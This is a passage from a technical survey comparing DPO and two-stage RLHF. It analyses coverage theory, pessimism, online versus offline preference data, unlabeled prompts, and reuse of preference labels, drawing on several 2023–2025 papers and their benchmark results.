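D is the best response. A and B differ only in the second feature, so the many comparisons between them give an accurate estimate of its weight. The estimate of the first feature's weight, whose true value is −1, depends entirely on the single comparison of B with C. B wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted weight is positive, and the greedy policy picks A or B, which are at least 1 worse than D. More comparisons of A with B do not correct this error, so the expected suboptimality gap stays above 0.1 for every $n$.

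Zhu and colleagues repair this with pessimism, which means scoring each policy by the lowest value that the data leave plausible. Write $\bar\phi(\pi)$ for the average features of a policy's responses and $\Sigma$ for the average outer product of the feature differences in the labeled pairs. Leaving out some regularization terms, the pessimistic score is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \hat\omega^\top\bar\phi(\pi) - c_n\sqrt{\bar\phi(\pi)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi(\pi)},$$

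where $c_n$ shrinks like $\sqrt{d_R/n}$. The subtracted term is large when a policy relies on features that the comparisons rarely tested. In the example, the deduction for D shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, while the deduction for A and B does not shrink, because only one comparison ever bears on their first feature.

The resulting bound on the gap is $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ times a coefficient that depends on how well the data cover the best policy's features. This is single-policy coverage, and Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order. With a linear reward, coverage depends on features, so a dataset can cover a response it does not contain. For example, the data cover D well although no labeler saw it, because its feature is the one that separates A from B.

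They also suggest that the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF acts as a kind of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near text the model has been trained on. The four-response example shows that this analogy can be loose. Suppose B has won its one comparison, and the fitted weight on the first feature has risen as far as the cap on the weights' length allows. A then has a fitted reward of about 1.5 and D about 0.1. If the reference policy picks all four responses equally often and $\beta=0.1$, the regularized optimum picks D about once in a million times. If the reference policy instead writes only A and B, which make up most of the data, the penalty rules D out altogether. The KL penalty discourages responses that are rare under the reference policy, whereas pessimism discourages responses whose rewards the comparisons leave uncertain. The two coincide only when the labeled responses resemble the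 reference policy's own.

### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare DPO with two-stage RLHF in terms of coverage. They assume the labeled responses come from the reference policy, and they measure coverage by the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over all prompts and responses.

- **Global coverage** requires this ratio to be at most $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every policy. A policy can put all its probability on one response, so the condition amounts to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\ge 1/C_{\text{glo}}$ for every response.
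- **Local coverage** requires the ratio to be at most $C_\kappa$ only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $\kappa$.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses, and let $J$ be the regularized value. Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})=O\big(C_{\kappa}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)\ \text{ with } \kappa=\frac{2R'}{\beta},$$

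where $R'$ is the largest absolute value that the learned reward can take.

Both proofs start from the fact that each method returns the best policy for its own learned reward. The gap is then at most the average reward error on the optimal policy's responses minus the average error on the learned policy's responses. But the error is known to be small only on the reference policy's responses. Extending the bound from those responses to another policy's multiplies it by the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities, which introduces the coverage constant.

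RLHF needs only the local constant because its KL divergence from the reference policy is bounded. The RLHF policy maximizes fitted reward minus the KL penalty, so it must score at least as well on this objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. Its fitted reward can exceed the reference policy's by at most $2R'$, so its KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$. DPO has no such limit, because nothing caps its implicit reward on responses missing from the data.

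Song and colleagues also prove that DPO can fail completely without global coverage. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B but never C, and the true rewards are shifted by a constant so that the optimal policy's normalizer is 1, which changes no preferences. If DPO's implicit reward is 0.01 too low on both A and B, with $\beta=0.1$, the comparison between A and B is still exactly right. But the probabilities of A and B are both multiplied by $e^{-0.1}$, and the missing 9.5% goes to C. Since the reference policy gives C zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the regularized value is minus infinity.

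That minus infinity comes from dividing by zero and has nothing to do with how bad C is. If the reference policy wrote C once in a million times, putting 9.5% on C would add about 0.11 to the KL penalty, and at a probability of $10^{-100}$ it would add about 2.2. A language model computes its probabilities with a softmax, which never outputs an exact zero, so global coverage always formally holds for it, but with a huge constant. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than $10^{450}$ possible 100-token responses, so the least likely one has a probability below $10^{-450}$, and $C_{\text{glo}}$ is above $10^{450}$.

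The local constant is hardly better than the global one. Mixing a small chance $p$ of one response into the reference policy, where that response has probability $q$, gives a KL divergence of at most $p\log(1/q)$. A budget of $\kappa$ therefore allows $p=\kappa/\log(1/q)$. For $q=10^{-450}$ and $\kappa=20$, this gives $p\approx 0.02$ and a probability ratio of about $0.02/q$ on that response, so the local constant is at least about 2% of the global one. The two differ dramatically only when the reference policy gives some responses zero probability, because the global constant is then infinite while the local one can stay finite.

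There is a better argument for RLHF if the optimization is exact. The closed-form optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and renormalizes, so no response's probability rises by more than a factor of $e^{2R'/\beta}$, whatever its length. With fitted rewards between −0.5 and 0.5 and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. The typical reward error would still have to be below about 0.00005 for the bound to be informative, but the factor doesn't depend on the number of possible texts.

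The argument then depends on the cap on the learned reward. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also fail in their example if the reward model gave C an unbounded score. They rule this out because practitioners clip or normalize rewards. But the cap can be loose. Xu and colleagues clipped reward scores at 20 and used $\beta=0.1$, which guarantees only that the KL divergence is at most 400.

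### Regularizing DPO on its own samples

Song and colleagues turned their analysis into an algorithm, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of labeled pairs. The current policy then generates new responses to the prompts, and the update also lowers the probability of responses that this policy is much more likely to generate than the reference policy is. HyPO needs no reward model, value model or new labels. It adds to DPO only the part of PPO that keeps the policy close to the reference on responses the policy itself generates.

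They tested it on Reddit summaries with two Pythia models, using GPT-4 as judge and three random seeds.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The 4.3-point gain on the smaller model could be noise, since both methods' scores varied by about 2.5 points between seeds. The 6.1-point gain on the larger model is more convincing. With five passes over the data instead of one, HyPO also drifted less from the reference policy than DPO did. But HyPO's win rates were still below published results for PPO on this task, so penalizing drift on the policy's own samples recovers only part of PPO's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may also generalize better than DPO's implicit reward,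 and Razin and colleagues later measured this advantage on new UltraFeedback pairs.

For general chat, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0 to 28.4 with DPO and 30.7 with HyPO. On MT-Bench, where a model grades answers to two-turn questions out of 10, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

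In these comparisons, the two methods end up at different distances from the reference policy. A DPO run with a larger $\beta$ would also have stayed closer to it and might have gained some of the same points. A fair test would compare win rates at equal KL divergence.

The KL column also roughly measures coverage. KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so the largest ratio must be at least the exponential of the KL. This lower bound is $e^{69}$, or about $10^{30}$, for the 2.8-billion-parameter DPO policy, and more than $10^{11}$ even for the policy with the lowest KL in the table. Multiplying these constants by any realistic reward error gives bounds far above the range of the reward.

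Yet these policies differ only moderately from the reference on each token. The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so a divergence of 69 is about 1.3 per token, which makes each token around four times as likely as before. These factors multiply, so the ratio for the whole response is enormous. Under any theory that measures coverage by whole-response ratios, long texts will almost never be covered, even when the model has changed only moderately.

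### The claim that DPO has more ways to go wrong

Xu and colleagues make a related argument in the paper where they found that PPO outperformed DPO. They prove that the policies RLHF can return are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss. If this is right, DPO can find every solution that PPO can, including those that exploit a faulty reward, plus some that PPO cannot.

The first half of the proof shows that a policy that is optimal for a best-fitting reward also minimizes the DPO loss. This holds for unrestricted policies and exact optimization, and it follows from the substitution that turns the reward loss into the DPO loss.

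For the second half, they give a case with three responses and a single comparison, in which A beat B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss here is $\log\big(1+(\pi(B)/\pi(A))^\beta\big)$. It is zero whenever B has zero probability, however the policy divides the rest between A and C. So a policy that writes the unseen response C 90% of the time and A otherwise minimizes the DPO loss. RLHF can never return this policy, because its solution multiplies each response's reference probability by some factor, and the reference probability of C is zero.

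The example depends on the reference policy giving C zero probability. If it gave C one chance in a million, the implicit reward of C under the 90% policy would be about 1.5 higher than that of A, at $\beta=0.1$. A reward model that scored C 1.5 above A would fit the single comparison just as well, and RLHF would then return the same policy. Every DPO policy is the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same set of solutions when the reference policy gives every response some probability, unless something like clipping limits the learned reward.

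The example also needs a loss of exactly zero, which requires an infinite difference in reward between A and B. Song and colleagues object that labelers would then never prefer B. Their own example with C avoids this problem by using bounded rewards. There, the labels determine the ratio of A's probability to B's, but they still don't determine how much probability C should get.

Both proofs show that a bad minimizer exists, but not that training would find it. Suppose the policy keeps one independent score per response, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and starts from the reference. Each gradient step on the pair raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount, and leaves C's unchanged. The combined probability of A and B then grows and C's falls, so plain DPO training would move away from the 90% policy. For DPO to favor unseen responses, the updates for A and B must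 also raise C's score, which can happen in a neural network because all responses share the same weights.

Xu and colleagues created a toy task with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each, where the best response was the one whose number matched the prompt. They used small neural networks for the policy and the reward model, and included only some of the pairs in the preference data. DPO raised the probability of some responses that were missing from the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar errors on missing responses, but PPO still learned the best response to each prompt because the KL penalty limited the effect of these errors.

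This supports their view that DPO is more exposed to missing data. However, the reference probability in that case was 0.11, not zero, so the subset theorem does not explain the result. Both methods could in principle reach the same solutions, but they found different ones.

### Unseen responses can also be the best ones

Moving probability to unseen responses can be correct. In a second example, Song and colleagues give three responses the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the data compare only the first two. If the reward is linear, it changes by the same amount from the first response to the second as from the second to the third, so if the second beats the first, the third is best. The printed reward weights make the unseen response the worst of the three, but swapping them gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and the example then works as they describe. At $\beta=1$ with a uniform reference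 policy, the optimal policy gives the unseen response 99% probability, and the probability of both labeled responses falls.

They suggest this explains why DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses as well as rejected ones, a pattern several teams had noticed. In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, the comparisons involved only the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and an online method raised the probability of the best response and lowered that of the preferred ones.

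With the shared features removed and 500 responses given independent rewards, DPO trained on comparisons among half of the responses raised the average probability of the unseen half, though the data contained no evidence that those responses were good. By the argument above, plain gradient descent on independent scores from a uniform start can only lower that probability, so the rise probably comes from the optimizer or the starting point. The contrast still illustrates that coverage has to be judged by what the model can generalize from as well as by which responses appear in the data.

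### Bringing the reference policy closer to the labeled data

In practice, the labeled responses often come from models other than the reference policy. Xu and colleagues tested whether reducing this mismatch helps DPO. On SafeRLHF, they began with a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, then fine-tuned it further on SafeRLHF's safe responses and used the result as the new starting point and reference. On APPS, they compared the pretrained version of Code Llama 13B with a version fine-tuned on the task. The APPS figures are averages over problems, with five attempts at each.

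| Task and measure | Reference model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | Alpaca SFT | 55.4% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | Alpaca SFT, then SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | 99.6% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness | Alpaca SFT | −4.19 | 1.69 |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness | Alpaca SFT, then SFT on safe responses | −1.62 | 4.47 |
| APPS, problems solved | Pretrained | 0.24% | 13.8% |
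| APPS, problems solved | SFT | 12.8% | 15.1% |

DPO improved on every measure, and on APPS it went from solving almost no problems to solving nearly as many as PPO. Xu and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between the reference model and the data hurts DPO more than PPO. The APPS result strongly supports this, although PPO also had the advantage of having the tests run on all its outputs.

The SafeRLHF results are less clear. PPO's safety rate was already at its ceiling and could not improve. The extra fine-tuning raised helpfulness scores, which had room to improve for both methods, by 2.8 for PPO and 2.6 for DPO. Fine-tuning on safe responses also teaches safety directly, so some of DPO's 16-point safety gain may come from a better starting model rather than from coverage.

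When Xu and colleagues also dropped the pairs in which both responses were unsafe, DPO's safety rate rose to 80.8% and its helpfulness to 2.46. Dropping pairs reduces coverage in the ordinary sense, so coverage alone would not predict an improvement. They attribute it to removing noisy or contested comparisons. The same filter raised PPO's helpfulness to 5.88 but lowered its safety rate to 92.6%.

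Iterative DPO, which trains on pairs the model writes itself, reached a safety rate of 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. Helpfulness fell to about −3.2, so training on these pairs closed only the safety gap.

Coverage theory also predicts that DPO should degrade more than PPO when the data become narrower. Xu and colleagues trained models with both methods on HH-RLHF and on a subset of it that contains only helpfulness comparisons.

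| Training data | SFT | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HH-RLHF | 0.532 | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.103 |
| Helpfulness subset | 0.532 | 0.544 | 0.602 | 0.058 |

PPO's lead in points shrank on the narrower data, which is the opposite of the prediction. But DPO kept only about 14% of its improvement over SFT while PPO kept 38%, so the result does fit the prediction when losses are measured as proportions. The subset also has fewer pairs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coverage from that of sample size.

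### The same responses in a different order

The strongest evidence against coverage as an explanation comes from *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The Google DeepMind team used T5 models and four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and Chatbot Arena.

Their design removes most of the confusion in comparisons of PPO with DPO. On each dataset, they trained a large preference model with 11 billion parameters, used it to relabel all the original pairs, and treated its labels as the truth. They trained an offline policy directly on those pairs. For the online policy, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to label new responses that the policy generated during training. The two policies differed only in where their training responses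 came from. Both had 770 million parameters and used the IPO (identity preference optimization) loss, a relative of DPO's that pulls the difference between the two log ratios toward a fixed target.

The online policies won more often at the same KL divergence on all four datasets, and their best results were also higher. The gap was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, KL weights and training lengths for the offline policies but only one setting for the online ones, so tuning didn't cause the gap. They then tested five explanations.

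An online policy sees more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains, which may explain why it performs better. One experiment tested this by saving every pair that the online run generated, about 128,000 over 4,000 steps of 32 pairs each. Training offline on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. When the pairs were shuffled, a new policy trained offline on the same responses and labels did little better than the ordinary offline policy. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where training on shuffled data came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, and performance dropped only when the order was thoroughly mixed.

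Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training fails because weak models wrote the responses. They had the finished online policy write both responses in each pair and the large preference model label them. Offline training on this high-quality data improved only slightly on the SFT model and ended far below the policy that wrote the data.

A policy trained offline also works as a classifier of preference pairs, and Tang and colleagues found that it was less accurate than a preference model. Preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. But among the offline policies, higher accuracy did not go with a higher win rate. The online policies wrote better responses even though their accuracy on the original pairs was at or slightly below chance. The probability of the winning responses fell in every run, and it fell most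 in the offline ones.

Replacing IPO with a simpler loss, which imitates the better response in each pair and ignores the other, did not close the gap between online and offline training, except on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, unlike with IPO, the policy trained on shuffled online data matched the online policy.

Enlarging the policy to 3 and then 11 billion parameters, with the same preference model labeling the online data, slowly narrowed the gap between online and ordinary offline training but did not close it. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed faster, and substantially on two of the three reported datasets.

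Tang and colleagues conclude from the shuffling and high-quality-data results that coverage and quality alone cannot explain the gap, and that sampling from the current policy itself matters. They tested IPO, not PPO, but the shared loss makes their comparison cleaner than those in the benchmark studies.

### Whether the shuffled data test the theorem

"Coverage" means something different in this experiment than in Song and colleagues' theorem. Tang and colleagues gave the offline policy every response that the online policy had trained on, which covers the policies that the online run passed through. The theorem requires global coverage, meaning that the data must cover every policy, including those that an offline run might drift into when nothing corrects it. The shuffled data don't meet that requirement, so the offline policy's failure to match the online one is compatible with the theorem.

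The high-quality data fit the theorem well. The pairs came from a strong policy, so they covered a good policy but very little else. This is single-policy coverage, which suffices for a pessimistic learner but not for DPO in Song and colleagues' analysis. A policy trained only on comparisons between good answers gets no evidence about which other answers are bad. Tang and colleagues suspect that theory fails here because it assumes that the data include every possible response.

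But the shuffling result is still a problem for any explanation based on statistics alone. The online run and the shuffled run used the same pairs, labels and loss, and the exact minimizer of a loss does not depend on the order of the data, so a theory about exact minimizers predicts the same policy for both. The difference must come from the path training took. In the original order, each pair consists of responses the policy would currently write, so correcting them changes what it writes next. Shuffling means that many pairs concern responses the policy no longer writes or does not write yet.

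Order should matter less when the loss cannot so easily push probability toward unseen responses. It did matter less with the imitation loss, because raising the probability of the listed responses lowers the probability of the others. The results with larger policies point the same way. This is relevant to the benchmarks because their models mostly have 7 billion parameters or more, whereas the shuffling result was clearest at 770 million.

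Tang and colleagues also tested which data make offline training work by varying which models generated the two responses in a pair: the SFT model, or the online policy after 800 or 4,000 steps. Pairs that included a response from the SFT model worked best. A larger difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself. The original pairs were also hard to beat, and they resembled the SFT model's output because Tang and colleagues had trained that model on those responses. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that DPO improves when the reference model resembles the data.

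Offline training should therefore work best on a dataset generated by the starting model. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a model with DPO on such data, but PPO still performed better when training began from an SFT model. Matching the data to the starting policy does not remove the gap, because the policy changes during training while the preference pairs stay fixed.

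## Reusing the same labels through a reward model

A reward model can score any text, so PPO can keep generating training data without new labels. It can train on new responses to the prompts that labelers saw, or on responses to prompts they never saw. A developer can also reuse the comparisons themselves by making repeated passes over them, or by using the same dataset to fit the reward model and to train the policy. Of these options, plain DPO allows only repeated passes.

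### New responses without new judgments

Scoring new responses reduces the error in optimizing the policy but, as Swamy and colleagues pointed out, adds no evidence about human preferences.

Suppose rewards vary between a policy's responses with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model overrates those responses by 0.1 on average. If the trainer scores 100 responses, its estimate of the policy's average score under the reward model has a sampling error of about 0.1. With 10,000 responses, that error falls to about 0.01, but the overrating stays at 0.1. More samples help until the sampling error is small compared with the reward model's error. After that, the policy may just get better at exploiting the reward model's mistakes. When Ivison and colleagues continued PPO training, AlpacaEval scores kept rising, but scores on IFEval and grade-school mathematics fell.

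Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, set out the argument formally. They model the language model as a contextual bandit, in which a learner sees a situation (here a prompt), picks one action (a response) and earns a reward. They distinguish three errors:

- **Reward error**, $\varepsilon_r$, is the largest difference between the fitted and true reward over all prompts and responses.
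- **Response error** comes from averaging over a few responses instead of everything the policy might write.
- **Prompt error**, $\varepsilon_s$, comes from averaging over a limited set of prompts instead of all the prompts that users might send.

Reducing the reward error takes more labels. Sampling more responses from the policy reduces the response error, and adding unlabeled prompts reduces the prompt error, and both take only computing time. Once the response error is negligible, the estimated value of every policy is within $\varepsilon_r+\varepsilon_s$ of its true value. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the policy with the highest estimate is then at most $2(\varepsilon_r+\varepsilon_s)$ worse than the best one. Unlabeled prompts are plentiful, and Li and colleagues point to a public collection of one million real user prompts, about 16 times as many as Ivison and colleagues used per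 dataset.

The theorems of Nika and colleagues assume an oracle that exactly maximizes the fitted reward, so they already allow RLHF unlimited new responses. But the oracle maximizes it only on the dataset's prompts, so the resulting bound gives RLHF no benefit from unlabeled prompts.

### What extra prompts can change

Li and colleagues tested their argument on synthetic bandits, using linear models and neural networks. They compared DPO with two versions of policy optimization against a fitted reward, one with extra unlabeled prompts and one without. The version with extra prompts did best. In one of the main experiments, the policy and the reward model had the same features, so neither had a better representation, and the extra prompts still helped.

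That result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that the two methods tie when they share features. If the reward is linear and the policy log-linear in the same features, one parameter vector gives the regularized optimum on every prompt. The choice of prompts then can't matter, as long as they are varied enough to identify that vector. So the gain must come from a departure from those conditions, such as incomplete optimization, a limit on the parameters, or a different form of penalty.

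Extra prompts matter most when a policy has to trade reward on some prompts against reward on others. Suppose a policy must show its working on either every prompt or none. The reward model adds 1 for showing the working on mathematics prompts and subtracts 0.4 on chat prompts. If 10% of the training prompts are mathematics, showing the working changes the average reward by $0.1-0.36=-0.26$, and the policy learns not to do it. If half are mathematics, the change is $+0.3$, and the policy learns to do it, even though the labels and the reward model are the same. A policy that could distinguish mathematics from chat would learn to show its working only on mathematics under either mix.

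The bound is too loose to be useful for real prompts. Li and colleagues define the prompt error as the worst case over all policies and all rewards between 0 and 1, including rewards that treat every prompt separately. Real user messages seldom repeat, so this error stays close to 1 however many prompts the trainer collects, and the bound exceeds the range of the reward.

The comparison with DPO is also loose. DPO fits the policy to the comparisons without averaging a reward, and its derivation uses the exact optimum over all responses. Li and colleagues instead describe it as maximizing the fitted reward averaged over the two labeled responses to each prompt, which would give it a large response error.

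They also point to imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's behavior. Earlier work had proved that inferring a reward and then practicing beyond the expert's examples can outperform direct copying. The analogy is imperfect because practice in imitation learning can teach the learner how its environment responds, whereas the result of a language model writing a token is known in advance.

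### Unlabeled prompts in the benchmarks

In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization experiment, PPO had extra unlabeled prompts but still performed slightly worse than DPO. Ivison and colleagues tested the effect of prompts more directly by holding each reward model fixed and changing only PPO's training prompts.

They first targeted GSM, a grade-school mathematics benchmark on which the SFT model scored 46%. They trained on prompts from GSM's training set, on mathematics prompts from other datasets, or on 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts. With GSM prompts and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the best policy reached 62%. This is a large gain from unlabeled prompts, but most of it did not require prompts matched to the benchmark, since PPO trained on the full set of UltraFeedback prompts with a 70-billion-parameter reward model had already reached 58%.

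Smaller reward models did not benefit in the same way. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with any prompts from outside UltraFeedback. Two stronger reward models also performed poorly on the mathematics prompts from other datasets. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the weaker reward models generalize poorly to prompts unlike those in their training data.

They then tried to improve overall performance by adding 20,000 mathematics and 20,000 coding prompts to UltraFeedback's and sampling 60,908 from the combined set. The table shows how the scores changed compared with training on UltraFeedback prompts alone. "Mixture" means the reward model was trained on several preference datasets.

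| Reward model | GSM | Coding | Average over all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| 13B, mixture | −0.5 | −3.0 | −0.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | −1.5 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| 70B, mixture | +0.5 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Mean | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

The new prompts did not help even with mathematics and coding, the skills they targeted. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already varied enough. Adding the new prompts without dropping any old ones did not help either.

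With Llama 3 8B and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the same change lowered PPO's average score from 65.8 on UltraFeedback prompts to 58.9 on the mixed prompts, below the SFT model's 61.3. The reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. A drop that large in a single run may mean training went wrong, so I would not read much into its size.

These results show a drawback of training on unfamiliar prompts that the bound of Li and colleagues does not capture. The bound uses the worst-case reward error over all prompts, so training on unfamiliar prompts does not change that error. In practice, a reward model is more accurate on prompts like those it learned from, and new prompts can add more reward error than they remove in prompt error. Extra prompts also can't explain PPO's 0.7-point lead over DPO in the main comparison, where both methods used the same prompts.

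### One dataset for both stages

Two-stage RLHF often uses the same dataset twice, once to fit the reward model and once to supply prompts for training the policy. Nika and colleagues write their algorithm this way, but they note that their guarantees require independent data in the two stages. The standard remedy is to split the dataset, which doesn't change the rate because each part still grows in proportion to $n$.

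Using half the labels for the reward model multiplies the constant on the $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ term by $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. DPO has only one stage, so it avoids this increase. But the policy stage needs prompts, not labels, so an even split wastes labels. Reserving 10% of the data for the policy stage raises the term by only about 5%, and using unlabeled prompts from the same source does not raise it at all.

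Independence matters because a reward model can make errors specific to the prompts it was trained on. If it has memorized that one response won, it may overrate similarly worded responses to the same prompt. A policy trained on the same prompts would repeatedly receive these inflated scores, which fresh prompts would not trigger. The risk is small for a linear reward with far fewer features than comparisons, and larger for a network with billions of parameters.

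Ivison and colleagues trained PPO on the same prompts as its reward model, so the independence condition fails in the cleanest benchmark comparison. PPO still outperformed DPO. A direct test would be to train one PPO policy on the reward model's prompts and another on held-out prompts from the same dataset.

Reusing data in both stages can also be deliberate. PPO normally discards the labeled responses once the reward model is trained. The algorithm in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) keeps them and has the policy start some of its responses from states in the labeled data, such as partway through a preferred response, rather than from the prompt. On Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF, GPT-4 judged the algorithm's outputs better than those of both PPO and DPO. Ordinary PPO therefore seems to miss useful information in the labeled data that the reward model doesn't capture.

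### Repeated passes over the comparisons

Training a reward model on the same comparisons many times creates a different problem. OpenAI researchers had noticed that its error on new comparisons can start to rise after a single pass over the data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace this to responses that appear in few comparisons.

Their example works like the earlier one with four responses. Response A has a true reward of 1, B and C each have a reward of 0, and the data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C. If C wins its comparison with A, the best fit to the data gives C an infinitely higher reward than A.

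Stopping training early avoids this. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one gradient step from equal rewards, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. If A beat B in 731 of their 1,000 comparisons and lost its only comparison with C, the scores are proportional to 461 for A, −462 for B and 1 for C, so A ranks first. With small gradient steps, most of the difference between A's and B's scores develops in less than 1% of the training time it takes to rank C above A.

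But one step can also rank responses incorrectly, because it scores each response by its wins minus its losses, which can favor responses that were compared more often. A response that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons scores 200, while one that wins 90 of 100 against the same opponent scores 80.

The theorem behind the example guarantees an arbitrarily large error with a probability of at least 9%, for any $n$ above 500. It assumes that rewards can be unlimited and that comparisons of A with C become rarer as $n$ grows. If each pair has a fixed share of the comparisons, the fitted reward converges to the true one.

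To allow more passes, Zhu and colleagues change the labels during training. After each pass, the label for a pair moves toward the reward model's own prediction:

$$z_{t+1} = (1-b)\,z_t + b\,\sigma\big(\hat r_{t+1}(x,y_1)-\hat r_{t+1}(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $z_t$ starts at 1 if $y_1$ won and 0 if it lost, and $b$ sets how fast the label moves. For pairs that appear often, the reward adjusts quickly and matches the observed win rate before the labels change much. For rare pairs, the labels drift to one half before the reward has moved, so the reward model treats the two responses as nearly equal.

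This still depends on stopping in time. The only fixed point of the continuous version of these equations is a tie for every pair, so a reward model trained this way for long enough loses everything it learned. The accuracy guarantee applies only when the reward model has had time to learn but the labels have barely changed. Zhu and colleagues set $b=0.7$ in their language-model experiments, which leaves a label only 9% of its original weight after two passes, so the guarantee does not cover those experiments.

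The method still worked in experiments. Zhu and colleagues relabeled HH-RLHF with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, treated its scores as the true reward, and trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the result. With ordinary training, the error on new comparisons began to rise after one or two passes through the data, while with changing labels it kept falling. They then trained a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO against each type of reward model. The true reward fell after a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the one trained on changing labels. They used the version of each reward model with the lowest validation error, so the gain is in addition to any from early stopping.

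The study did not include DPO. DPO minimizes the same loss with an implicit reward, so it should also be vulnerable to rare comparisons, and it made three passes over the labels in Ivison and colleagues' main comparison. But in Swamy and colleagues' experiments, a second pass raised DPO's win rate on Reddit summaries, so overfitting after one pass is not a general explanation for DPO's deficit.

### Relabeling new responses for DPO

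DPO can also use a reward model, by training on new responses that the reward model has ranked, as in the online DPO of Swamy and colleagues. If the reward model was trained only on the original comparisons, this method reuses the original labels, as PPO does. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) notes that many iterative versions of DPO label the new pairs with an extra reward model or a strong language model such as GPT-4. GPT-4's labels are new judgments, so a gain from them does not measure the value of reusing the original labels.

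Relabeling could in principle close the whole gap. If the labels on new pairs follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the fitted reward, the pairs cover all responses, and the policy class contains the optimum, then the policy that minimizes DPO's loss also maximizes the two-stage RLHF objective. But relabeled data often keep only the ranking. Swamy and colleagues, for example, trained on the best and worst of 25 summaries. A pair with scores of 2.0 and 1.9 then gets the same label as a pair with scores of 2.0 and −3.0, although the implied win probabilities are 52% and 99%.

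The experiments that come closest to measuring the effect are ones already discussed.

| Study | Measure | DPO on original labels | DPO on relabeled responses | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | HH-RLHF, reward score | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Xu and colleagues | SafeRLHF, safe responses | 71.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | SafeRLHF, helpfulness | −1.62 | about −3.2 | 4.47 |
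| Swamy and colleagues | Reddit summaries, win rate with Pythia 2.8B | 54.9% | 60.8% | not run |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Average of seven benchmarks, four models with SFT | not run | 35.7 | 39.3 |

The effect of relabeling on the PPO–DPO gap varies by dataset. The clearest estimate, from a single 7-billion-parameter model on a single dataset, HH-RLHF, is that relabeling removes roughly two thirds of the gap in both the reward score and the human raters' margin. On SafeRLHF, relabeling widened the helpfulness gap.

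The choice of pairs also matters. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sorted samples into seven groups by how far their rewards were from the average for the prompt, then built 21 preference datasets, one for each pairing of groups. DPO worked best when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the average. With pairs chosen this way, performance rose steadily as the number of samples per prompt grew.

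Taking the lowest-scoring sample would be simpler, but it would not stay at that position as the number of samples grows. If rewards are normally distributed, the lowest of 10 samples is about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of 200 is about 2.7 below. The method also depends on a strong reward model, as its developers acknowledge, so it would work less well with one fitted to a few thousand comparisons.

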